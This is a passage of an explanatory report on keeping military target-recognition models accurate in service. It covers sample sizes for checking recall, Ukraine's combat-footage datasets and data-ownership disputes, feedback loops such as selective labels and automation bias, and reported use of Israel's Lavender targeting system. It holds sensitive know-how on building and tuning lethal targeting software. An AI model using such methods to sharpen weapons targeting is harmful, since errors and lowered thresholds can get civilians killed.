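Suppose a navy wants to notice if recall falls from 0.90 to 0.80. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if recall is still 0.90 (a one-sided 5% test), and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it really has fallen to 0.80 (80% power). The number of verified real targets it needs is about

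n = ((1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values corresponding to the 5% and the 80%. If 1% of contacts are targets, inspectors must check about 6,900 random contacts to find 69 targets. At 20 seconds each, that takes 38 hours, and far longer if a diver has to inspect them. Detecting a smaller fall, to 0.85, takes about 253 targets, or 25,300 contacts.

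Two other designs take less work. Inspectors can inspect a larger share of the contacts that scored just below the alarm threshold and correct for the uneven sampling in their calculations, although they will then see few of the mines that the model scored very low. A navy can also lay 69 dummy mines and count how many the software finds. This measures recall on the dummies, which may not look much like the enemy's mines.

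Other questions take far fewer labels to answer. Detecting a fall in precision from 67% to 50% takes about 50 inspected alarms, because nobody has to search through the contacts the model passed over. Detecting large overconfidence takes even fewer. Route Fifty's *Fixing ‘concept drift’*, a commentary for government technology managers, recommends labelling a few samples by hand and comparing the model's accuracy with its confidence. In a case like the Air Force one, ten answers would probably be enough. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of getting six or fewer out of ten right, while one that is right 25% of the time almost certainly will.

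Hand checks also contain errors, and human analysts in the Maven tests were wrong about one time in six. If an analyst and a model both overlook vehicles under netting, recall measured on the sample will be high no matter how many vehicles the enemy covers. Only a different source, such as another sensor or someone on the ground, would reveal the missed vehicles.

### Battle damage assessment as ground truth

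Strikes can also provide labels. Battle damage assessment means finding out what a strike hit and how much damage it did. If a missile hit something that software had reported as a tank, pictures of the wreck may show whether it was one.

These assessments have a poor record. In the 1991 Gulf War, a pilot's report had to be backed by video or other imagery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue*. Even so, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that many postwar claims about the performance of advanced weapons were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

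The counts from Kosovo in 1999 disagree much more widely. Military leaders first claimed to have destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks, according to an article from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2019). NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, soon reduced the number to 110. A reassessment that September counted 93 tanks hit, 26 of them total losses. The commander of the Serbian forces admitted to 13, which many people still think is closer to the truth. He had an obvious reason to give a low number, and *True Blue* notes that the Kosovo review used stricter criteria and better data than the one in 1991. But Serbian forces had hidden their vehicles and put out decoys, which pilots attacked. Recording a decoy as a destroyed tank is especially harmful for monitoring, because it counts one of the model's mistakes as a success.

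Strike records also cover only the objects someone decided to hit. They contain nothing about targets the software missed, so they can't show its recall. They probably overstate its precision too, since commanders tend to strike the detections analysts are surest of. And the software can't reliably assess strike results by itself, as Maven's trouble with turretless tanks showed.

### Monitoring a platform that is out of contact

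A submerged vehicle or a jammed drone can't send its images to anyone for checking, but some of the monitoring can run on board. Storing a count of images for each of ten bins takes almost no memory, and Lee and colleagues' method reuses features that the detector has already computed.

Short missions limit what these checks can find. The stability index needs around 200 independent records to be usable, and successive video frames are so alike that 200 of them contain much less information than 200 independent records. Flags on single images suit a short flight better, but a flag is weak evidence that the model is wrong. The radar and object-detection experiments of 2025 and 2026 were run on recorded data, not aboard vehicles in combat.

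A vehicle's useful responses to an alarm depend on its task. A mine-hunting drone can mark the area as not properly searched and save its raw images for analysts. An attack drone that has lost its link in the last few hundred metres can only carry on or break off, and someone has to make that choice before launch. If it carries on and explodes, any record it hasn't transmitted is lost.

### Who acts on an alarm

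An alert is only useful if someone has the authority and time to respond. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy for safe deployment that specifies the immediate action after an alert, how to assess the alert's impact, and how to correct the cause. In a military programme, these jobs fall to different people. The operator can stop relying on the software within minutes. The developer has to find out whether the cause is a worn sensor or a new kind of target, and the programme office decides whether to pay for retraining. US policy doesn't settle when that office must act, so an alert may reach someone who has no obligation to respond.

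Too many alarms make this worse because, as Singh warns, engineers start to ignore them or switch them off. Haste can have the same effect, and reportedly did before the Minab strike.

A reasonable arrangement would be for a simple alarm on the input data to trigger a hand check, and for only the hand check to trigger retraining. Inspecting a few dozen of the model's detections can show whether precision has collapsed. Recall takes a much larger sample to measure, which can wait until there is reason to suspect that recall has fallen. The operator needs an interim instruction, such as treating the area as unsearched, because the inspection may take days and ships may be waiting to pass.

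## Collecting and labelling data from the field

Once a manual check has shown that a model needs retraining, its developers need new labelled examples. Raw recordings are often plentiful. Ukraine probably holds more recent combat footage than any other country, but only a tiny part of it appears to be labelled.

### What the sensors record

A reconnaissance drone records daylight or thermal video, along with the time, its position and the angle of its camera. A satellite delivers single, very large images. A mine-hunting vehicle stores its depth and heading along with sonar echoes, which software turns into images. If a recognition model runs on board, its outputs belong in the record too.

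Much of this data can't travel by radio or sound. An underwater acoustic link carrying 5 kilobits a second would need almost half an hour to send a one-megabyte image, so a mine-hunting crew copies the data after recovering the vehicle. An attack drone doesn't come back, so the only record is the video its pilot received, interference included, and that video ends when the link does. If an onboard computer then flies the last few hundred metres, the recording lacks the part of the flight in which the model was used.

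When storage is short, developers can keep one video frame a second instead of 30, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They can also prioritise images where the model's confidence was low or the operator overruled its output. But they still need a random sample of the rest, or the collection will be biased towards what the model already detects.

One of Ukraine's largest archives of drone footage comes from OCHI, a non-profit system that in 2022 started showing commanders the video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its team only later realised that the footage was worth storing. By late 2024 OCHI had gathered 2 million hours from more than 15,000 crews and was adding five or six terabytes a day, its founder said in Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. These figures work out at about 2,000 hours a day on average, with each hour taking up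 3 gigabytes or less. Video of that size is heavily compressed, which can blur a distant vehicle only a few pixels wide.

*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives almost the same total for a portal that the government opened to allies in March 2026. The figure is probably OCHI's old total applied to a different archive, because at its earlier pace OCHI alone would have added about another million hours by then.

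### From video to labelled examples

Ukraine's main state platform for training AI models is Avengers Labs. It comes from the defence ministry team behind DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share a live picture of the battlefield. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Avengers Labs holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

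The 5 million frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, but at 30 frames a second they would make only about 46 hours of video, so little of what is filmed ends up as training data. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that it is hard to get enough properly labelled and cleaned data, and that the quality of the labels matters far more than that of the model. If each frame takes a person 30 seconds to label, 5 million take about 42,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work.

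A labeller draws a box around each object and assigns it a class from a fixed list. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, describes the Avengers dataset as manually labelled. Software can speed up labelling by carrying a box from one frame to the next, or by proposing boxes for a person to correct. Almost anyone can mark a truck in the open, but it may take a trained analyst to identify a launcher under netting.

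Labellers disagree more than simple percentages suggest. Suppose two analysts each go through 1,000 frames, each marks 50 as containing a vehicle, and they agree on 950 frames. They sound 95% consistent. But they agree on only 25 of the 75 frames that either of them marked, and most of the agreement concerns empty fields. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

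κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

When two labellers disagree, the easiest solution is to ask a third and take the majority answer. If each of the three is right 84% of the time on a yes-or-no question, roughly the accuracy of the human analysts in the Maven tests, the majority is right about 93% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But three people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake. A senior analyst can decide instead, ideally with a picture from another sensor. When nobody can tell, a broader label such as "tracked vehicle" is better than a guess.

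Many labelling disagreements are about terminology. If one unit's "armoured carrier" is another's "fighting vehicle", the model receives conflicting labels for the same object. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, says in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* that Ukraine created one military dataset with standard tags and categories, held in DELTA. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that most of this standardisation came from practice rather than from a committee.

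### Getting secret footage to developers

Recordings are often stored on a classified network, while the engineers who need them work on an unclassified one. Moving a file up to a more highly classified network is fairly easy, because the main worry is malicious code. Moving it down is harder, because a reviewer has to work out what an outsider could learn from it. For example, a position stamp shows where a unit was flying, and the sharpness of the picture shows how good the camera is.

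Reviewers can delete the position and time from an image, but developers use both to check which places and seasons the data covers, and to avoid putting pictures from the same flight in both the training set and the test set. Sometimes the label is more secret than the image, for example when an intercepted radio call is the only evidence that an ordinary-looking truck carried a launcher.

Ukraine avoids much of this problem by having companies bring their models to the data. The government set the terms in Resolution No. 310 of 12 March 2026, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Approved companies may train and test models through the ministry's software, but they may not extract, copy or pass on the underlying data. Their licences are non-exclusive, and free for Ukrainian firms. Foreign defence authorities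 can join under a treaty or an access agreement. Ritters describes the allies' access as "direct", but the resolution rules out direct access.

In August 2026, Britain signed an agreement for access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the Ukrainian ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect troops still fighting. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset. The British government has invited up to a dozen of them to propose uses. The delay makes sense, but it holds back data on the newest disguises, which developers most need to see.

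In return, Britain cleared the missile-maker MBDA to release classified information on British parts of the SCALP cruise missile so that Ukraine can assemble it, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Germany had made its own data agreement, based on DELTA, in April. Ukraine also expects to use the resulting models. When the scheme opened, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the country would gain from faster development, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

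DroneXL found no such agreement with Washington as of late August. But American developers can get Ukrainian data privately from Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that offers half a million hours of drone footage for training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). It is unclear how much this footage would help them. Bondar told Reuters in 2024 that US officials and drone makers wanted data for a war with China in the Pacific more than pictures of Ukrainian fields and forests. That preference is well founded, since Maven's desert models did poorly in the Philippines.

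### Ukraine's figures and how often it updates its models

The Ukrainian ministry says that Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets, the same share the ministry reported in 2025. DroneXL points out that nobody outside the system has audited these claims. The volumes are plausible for a country with thousands of drones in the air. The unchanged 70% is harder to interpret because the ministry doesn't describe any test behind it. Frequent retraining may have offset Russian countermeasures, or the ministry may be repeating an old result.

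It is also unclear how often Ukraine updates its vision models. The ministry describes the Avengers dataset as continuously supplemented but doesn't say how often the models trained on it are updated. The clearest published figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their noise. According to CSIS, when a new type appears, the Zvook team needs about a week just to collect enough recordings for training, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. It would be risky to assume the same pace for drone cameras, because fixed microphones don't have to cope with netting, snow or new viewing angles.

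CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can quickly retrain such models for cheap onboard chips. This evidence comes mainly from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who know the systems well but have a reason to present them favourably. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed someone to modify and train their models for new environments.

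### A new vehicle with only twenty photographs

Suppose a new Russian air-defence vehicle appears, and the army has twenty usable pictures of it, all from two drone flights. A developer who trains on all twenty has none left for testing. If ten go into the test set and the model finds the vehicle in nine of them, its true recall could be from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if the ten pictures were independent. Pictures from the same flight are not independent, so the developer should train on one flight and test on the other.

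The best remedy is to collect more real images. Commanders can send drones or direct satellites to where the vehicle was last seen, and if troops capture a vehicle of that type, they can photograph it from every side. But this takes reconnaissance away from other work, and the enemy is probably hiding its newest equipment. A captured vehicle parked in a yard also lacks the mud, netting and crew it would have in action.

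Exercises are a safer source of data, and the organisers know what every object is. The UK Ministry of Defence plans to improve detection models for drones with representative data and feedback from live exercises. But an exercise usually has to use friendly vehicles or mock-ups, so the data is more useful for training a model on terrain and weather than on a new enemy vehicle.

Augmentation makes altered copies of real pictures. The developer crops them, changes the brightness, adds noise or pastes the vehicle onto other backgrounds. Each change must keep the label correct and the picture physically possible. Rotating an overhead photograph by 90 degrees does no harm, but in a side-looking sonar image a mine's shadow always points away from the sonar, and the same rotation would put the shadow where no real one could fall. If the developer starts with twenty pictures of a vehicle and makes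 a hundred altered copies of each, the 2,000 copies still show only the sides of the vehicle that appear in the original twenty.

Synthetic images can supply the missing angles. An artist or engineer builds a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, and software renders it from any direction, in any light. If part of the vehicle is unknown, such as its rear, the person building the model has to guess, and the recogniser will learn the guess. It may also learn quirks of the rendering software, which is perhaps one reason the recognition models in Rainey and colleagues' radar experiment did worse on real images than on simulated ones. Synthetic data is still worth using for a rare target, provided the test images are real.

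In practice, developers would combine all three and fine-tune an existing model. Until more real images arrive, it may be safer to have the model label the new vehicle "unknown military vehicle" for a person to check.

### American data in separate programmes

The United States has recordings from two decades of military operations, but they are scattered. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that too much of the data was "stranded" in separate programmes and databases, invisible to the operators and engineers who could use it. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, also quotes his warning that hoarding data is now a national security risk. Ukraine's problem is milder. Its footage is also often spread over several units and databases, according to Euromaidan Press, but much of it passes through DELTA.

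Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) gave every military department and component 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data, system interfaces and access methods. The same deadline applied to intelligence data. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office may now direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses one of its requests must justify this to a senior official within seven days.

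A Pentagon instruction of May 2021, cited in the memorandum, had already required the catalogues, so the departments had had more than four years to produce them. The deadline for refusals may matter more, because an office that wants to withhold its data now has to explain why. A developer can use a complete catalogue to find out that a recording exists, but someone still has to clean and label the recording.

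### Who owns the data and the model

The chief digital and AI office can release only data that the Pentagon holds and has the right to share. A contractor may have stored the recordings, paid for the labels and trained the model from an earlier one it built with its own money. US defence contracts have traditionally based the government's rights on who paid for development. That works fairly well for an ordinary program, but a recognition model can combine a company's software with footage that soldiers risked their lives to get.

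Each missing right blocks a different part of the retraining cycle.

| What the government lacks rights to | What it can't do without the supplier |
|---|---|
| Recordings | Have another company train a replacement on them |
| Labels | Correct them when the right answers change |
| Weights | Fine-tune the model or move it to another platform |
| Training records | Check that test images were not also training images |

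US policy gives programme offices little help here. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that controls on where training data comes from are scattered across supplementary documents, which leaves each office to interpret them for itself. Hegseth's memorandum tells programme managers to insist on open interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier to replace a model, but it doesn't give the government the weights or the data behind the old one.

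In Ukraine the dispute centres on Palantir, which helped create a second state platform, Brave1 Dataroom. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies could train models on its visual and thermal images of drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Valerii Markus, a serviceman and former chief sergeant, publicly asked what Ukraine receives in return for its combat data. The government has not said in its announcements who owns the datasets or whether Palantir may keep them or use them elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not and cannot reuse clients' data for its own purposes, but that is a general policy, not a term of this agreement.

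A ban on copying footage also doesn't stop a company from leaving Avengers Labs with a model trained on millions of frames, if its agreement allows it. Asters' list of the terms that each access agreement must settle includes territory, duration and confidentiality, but not ownership of the trained model. But the resolution counts AI models developed in the project as military goods, so Ukraine could probably use export controls to stop one from leaving the country. A separate government policy of April 2026 urges developers of defence technology to agree in writing who owns the results and who may use them.

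Suppliers have a reasonable case for keeping some things, such as model weights, which can reveal their methods. A firm that must hand its weights to a rival will charge more or decline to bid. A government that can't afford rights to everything should probably insist first on the recordings and their labels, because it can then pay someone else to train a new model. Weights without the data become less useful as conditions change.

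## How a system's own output shapes its next training data

A model in service affects the data that developers later use to judge and retrain it. Its alarms determine which objects people inspect, its suggestions influence the labels they give, and its detections influence where commanders send the next drone. If a language model writes reports, its text ends up in the files that later models read. Each of these feedback loops can make a model worse even when nothing on the battlefield has changed.

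### Misses that never return as training data

When people inspect only the objects that the software flags, they learn the right answer only for those objects. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in machine learning. Medical statisticians had described a similar problem, verification bias, in 1983. A hospital that gives the definitive test only to some patients gets a biased estimate of its first test's accuracy.

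Suppose a reconnaissance drone records 1,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. Twenty of the targets are a new type of launcher that the model misses. The model flags the other 80 targets, along with 40 objects that are not targets.

| | Known targets | New launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and inspected | 80 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 20 | 860 | 880 |

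Reviewers inspect the 120 flagged objects and find 80 real targets, so they record a precision of 67%. They never look at the other 880 objects, so they record no misses. The model therefore appears to find every target, although its true recall is 80%.

Retraining makes the problem worse if the developers use the 880 unflagged objects as "background", meaning examples of non-targets. They may be tempted to do so because a recogniser needs many such examples and nobody has to label these by hand. Only 20 of the 880 labels are wrong, about 2%, so a spot check could easily miss the problem. But those 20 are the only pictures of the new launcher in the set, and all of them train the model to ignore it. Before retraining, the model might have given the launcher a score of 0.3, and an operator who lowered the alarm threshold would have found it. Afterwards, the score may be so close to zero that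 lowering the threshold no longer helps.

If retraining otherwise goes perfectly, the next version flags the 80 known targets and none of the 40 ordinary objects. Its recall is still 80%, but the records show no errors, so the model appears to need no further work.

Leaving out the 880 objects avoids the false lesson but has much the same effect as label shift, because targets then make up two-thirds of the new examples, compared with a tenth of the objects in the field. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that hidden labels can also look like a change in the right answers, so engineers might mistake the effect of selective inspection for concept shift.

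*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every object is positive, but nine in ten are of a kind the model doesn't select. Retraining on the selected tenth moves the model's single weight to one end of its permitted range, while retraining on all the objects would move it to the other end. The objects don't react to the model, so selection alone causes the error.

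### Reviewers who accept the suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A Human Rights Watch (2024) review of Israel's digital targeting tools notes that studies have found that people check such output less closely and even rely on it when other information contradicts it. When people label data by reviewing a system's suggestions, each suggestion they accept carelessly becomes a training example.

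Let p be the model's true precision and a the share of alarms that a reviewer accepts without a real check. If the reviewer judges the rest correctly, then

recorded precision = p + a (1 − p)

In the drone example, p is 67%. If the reviewer accepts half of the alarms without checking them, the recorded precision is 83%, and 20 of the 100 confirmed targets are ordinary objects. The next version learns to flag more objects like those 20. The higher recorded precision also gives the reviewer a reason to check less. If a reaches 1, the reviewer accepts every alarm unchecked, and recorded precision is 100% however bad the model is.

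Objects the system misses can also go unlabeled in its next training data. When software proposes the boxes and a person corrects them, the person is probably more likely to overlook an object without a box than a box in the wrong place.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the model is hard to interpret because the model may be good or the reviewers may not be checking its labels. No armed force appears to have published figures that would distinguish between these explanations, so the size of this feedback loop in military labelling is unknown.

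### Sensors that follow earlier detections

The best-studied version of the third loop comes from police work. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police force that uses crime records to decide where to patrol. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the force draws a ball, sends its officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

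If a visit to one neighbourhood has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to the other an 11% chance, the share of patrols going to the second neighbourhood tends to 100%. If the two rates are equal, the long-run share depends on luck and on which balls are in the urn at the start. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the force keeps collecting data without ever learning that the neighbourhoods are alike.

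Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Allocating patrols in proportion to the estimated rates would have put 56.7% of the force in the busier of two districts, but the urn model put all of it there.

Police records usually include crimes that residents report as well as those that officers discover, and this weakens the loop. If the two sources have equal weight and residents report crimes at the true rate, the formula in the study gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct share. But residents' reports may also be skewed. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, the loop persisted even with many reports.

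The study also assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime. A force that only wants to find as many crimes as possible should send everyone to the 11% neighbourhood, provided the rates never change and it has measured them correctly. This argument for concentrating patrols is weak in war, because launchers can be mobile, and an enemy that notices where the drones fly has a reason to move its launchers elsewhere.

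The proposed fix is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in one of two neighbourhoods and 10% in the other, the force drops 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. An army can get much the same effect without discarding anything by counting detections per hour of drone flight. Ninety detections in 900 hours and ten in 100 hours are the same rate, although the second figure is less certain. An area that no drone visits has no rate, so some flights have to go where nobody expects to find anything.

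Armed forces point sensors at places where they have already found something. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how this has changed a military training set, so the feedback loop in military systems is an inference from the policing model.

### Summaries that turn into sources

Language models can create a feedback loop without any retraining. Suppose someone says in an intercepted call that a barn may hold a launcher. A model summarises the call but drops the word "may", and an analyst saves the summary. The next day another model reads the transcript and the summary and reports that two sources place a launcher in the barn, although both documents come from the same call.

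The effect can be large. Say the barn had a 10% chance of holding a launcher before the call, or odds of 1 to 9. If such a call is six times as likely when a launcher is there as when it isn't, the odds rise to 6 to 9, a 40% chance. Counting the summary as a second, independent call multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, an 80% chance. If developers later fine-tune a model on these files, the mistake also enters its weights.

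Parts of this loop exist in practice. According to AP (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer said the military uses Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it can check against its own targeting systems, and vice versa. This check is useful if the two systems draw on different evidence, but not if both rely on the same mistranslated call.

Mistranslation is a risk. Former Israeli commanders told the Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some Arabic-language tools failed on key slang. One person recalled that Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and that the software couldn't distinguish this from references to the fruit. Neither news report traces an error from a machine-made text into a file and back into a later model's answer, so the full loop is an inference.

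### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper examines what happens if an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the model has affected.

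Write D(θ) for the data that appear when the model with weights θ is in service, and R(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on D(φ). Each round of retraining picks the model that does best on the data produced under the previous one:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> R(θ<sub>t</sub>, θ)

Repeated retraining stops changing the model's weights at a stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data it produces.

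Three numbers determine whether the model is sure to get there. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If

ε < γ / β

retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

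An enemy who alternates between two kinds of camouflage netting could cause this, if developers retrain only on the latest images and each new model can no longer recognize the other kind. The obvious remedy is to keep the older images. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in a broader class of problems.

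Reaching a stable point doesn't guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Each coin has a visible mark, x, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θx, and the true chance is ½ + μx + εθx. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the lowest error is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these values are 0.25 and 0.33, with average squared errors of 0.188 and 0.183. The better model slightly exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. When ε is small, predictions affect the data only weakly and the two values of θ are close together.

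These guarantees apply only partly to target recognition. The recognisers are neural networks, whose loss does not generally curve upwards as the guarantees require. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) recasts the theory so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of directly on its weights. A more serious problem is that the original theory assumes the organisation sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the guarantee no longer holds if the organisation sees only the cases its model selected. The model that ignores the new launchers is a bad stable point, because its own records contain no error for retraining to correct.

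### What is known about Israel's targeting systems

The most detailed public accounts of how a military trained and checked a target-recommendation system concern Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. A companion system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for similar people in the rest of the population. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

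One source, who had worked with the team that trained the software, said the training data also included civil defence workers because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If so, the software learned to treat some civilians' communication patterns as signs that a person was a militant.

Human Rights Watch studied a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and believes the tool described was Lavender or one built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers train a model on a list of suspected militants and a much larger group of people without labels. If they treat everyone in that group as a civilian, they repeat the mistake made with the 880 objects. A standard correction is to estimate c, the share of all militants who are on the list, and divide the model's estimated probability that a person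 is on the list by c. This works only if the list is a random sample of militants. In the drone example, c is 0.8 overall but zero for the new launcher, whose score of zero stays zero when divided by 0.8. Israel's list was probably far from random, since a senior officer told +972 Magazine that the military had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

About two weeks into the war, according to the same report, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for sweeping use. This figure measures the system's precision but not how many militants it missed. A false alarm was the more dangerous error, though, because it could get a civilian and his family killed. If the 90% held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not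 affiliated with Hamas.

There is good reason to doubt that it held. The senior officer said the military lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. The officer also said that when the military defined "operative" more broadly, the software began to pick out police and civil defence staff. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

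The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also describe the tools as a preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the recommendations in a "target room".

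The denial that any such AI exists is hard to reconcile with the officer's talk. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system that finds dangerous people from a list of those already incriminated. The dispute over human review is harder to settle, because a rule can exist without people following it. The officers who spoke to +972 said they often spent about 20 seconds on a junior target, just to confirm that he was male. Sources told The Washington Post that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, that it cut this to one when the war began, and that some soldiers skipped the step. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

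The closest public evidence of a closed loop comes from the same 2023 talk. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, the unit used officers' feedback to improve the algorithm and updated its systems 150 times in ten days during the fighting of May 2021. The report doesn't say how many updates, if any, changed a model's weights.

No public source shows that approvals or strikes from the war that began in October 2023 became training labels. If they did, retraining could reinforce the software's errors, because an approval given after a 20-second check mostly repeats the software's classification, and killing a person doesn't establish that he was a militant. The Guardian asked the IDF how Unit 8200 keeps its models from making inaccuracies and biases worse, and received no answer.

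### Breaking the loops and what it costs

The simplest remedy for selective labels is to inspect a random sample of the unflagged objects. Inspecting 44 of the 880, or 5%, would find one of the 20 missed launchers on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none. Inspecting about 120 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but would double the inspection work.

One small audit is a poor measure of recall. Each object in the sample of 44 represents 20, so the estimated recall is 100% if the audit finds no launcher, 80% if it finds one and 67% if it finds two. Monitoring recall requires the larger samples calculated earlier. But developers need only one picture to learn that a new type exists, and they can then search the archive for others like it.

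Every object needs some chance of inspection. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that choose which of their options to try. If such a system randomises only among the options above a cutoff, it never corrects a score that is wrongly below it. Similarly, an audit confined to objects just under the alarm threshold never corrects a score that is wrongly far below it.

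Audits take the most resources where inspection needs a diver, another flight or a different sensor. A random audit of software that scores people would mean gathering more intelligence on people nobody suspects, which would intrude further on a population already under heavy surveillance.

Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determined whether doctors could learn if they would recover, and uses expert judgments for the missing outcomes. A panel could likewise judge the missing labels for people killed in strikes. Its labels would still be opinions, and the panel should include people with no stake in the original decision.

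Blind second labelling counters automation bias by having a second person label the same images without seeing the model's output. The set must include unflagged images, or the labeller will know that the model flagged every one. The 120 flagged objects and an audit sample of 120 make a suitable set, which takes two hours to label at 30 seconds an image. If ordinary reviewers record a precision of 83% and blind ones 67%, the formula above implies that the ordinary reviewers accept half of the alarms unchecked. Blind labellers lose the model's help, though, and will miss some targets that it found.

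Developers can correct for a model's influence only if they know which labels it affected. A useful record contains the model version, the model's score, whether the reviewer saw the suggestion before deciding, and how likely the object was to be selected for inspection. For text, it should also identify the original intercept, so that a call and its summary count as one source. Storage costs almost nothing, but someone has to change the labelling tools, and hurried analysts have to fill in the fields. The record is very hard to reconstruct later. According to the Washington Post, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former official doubted that even those who wrote the reports knew.

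Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to train on unflagged objects without labeling them background. The developer states a range for the chance that each object is a target, and the model is trained for roughly the worst case in that range. In a simulation of bank lending, this did almost as well as retraining with every label. But the range has to be right for each kind of image, not just on average. A range of 0 to 5% fits the 880 unflagged objects as a whole, since about 2% of them are targets, but it is wrong for a picture of the new launcher, where the true chance is close to 100%. A developer who doesn't know that the launcher exists can set the range correctly only by inspecting a random sample.

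## Retraining the model and delivering the update

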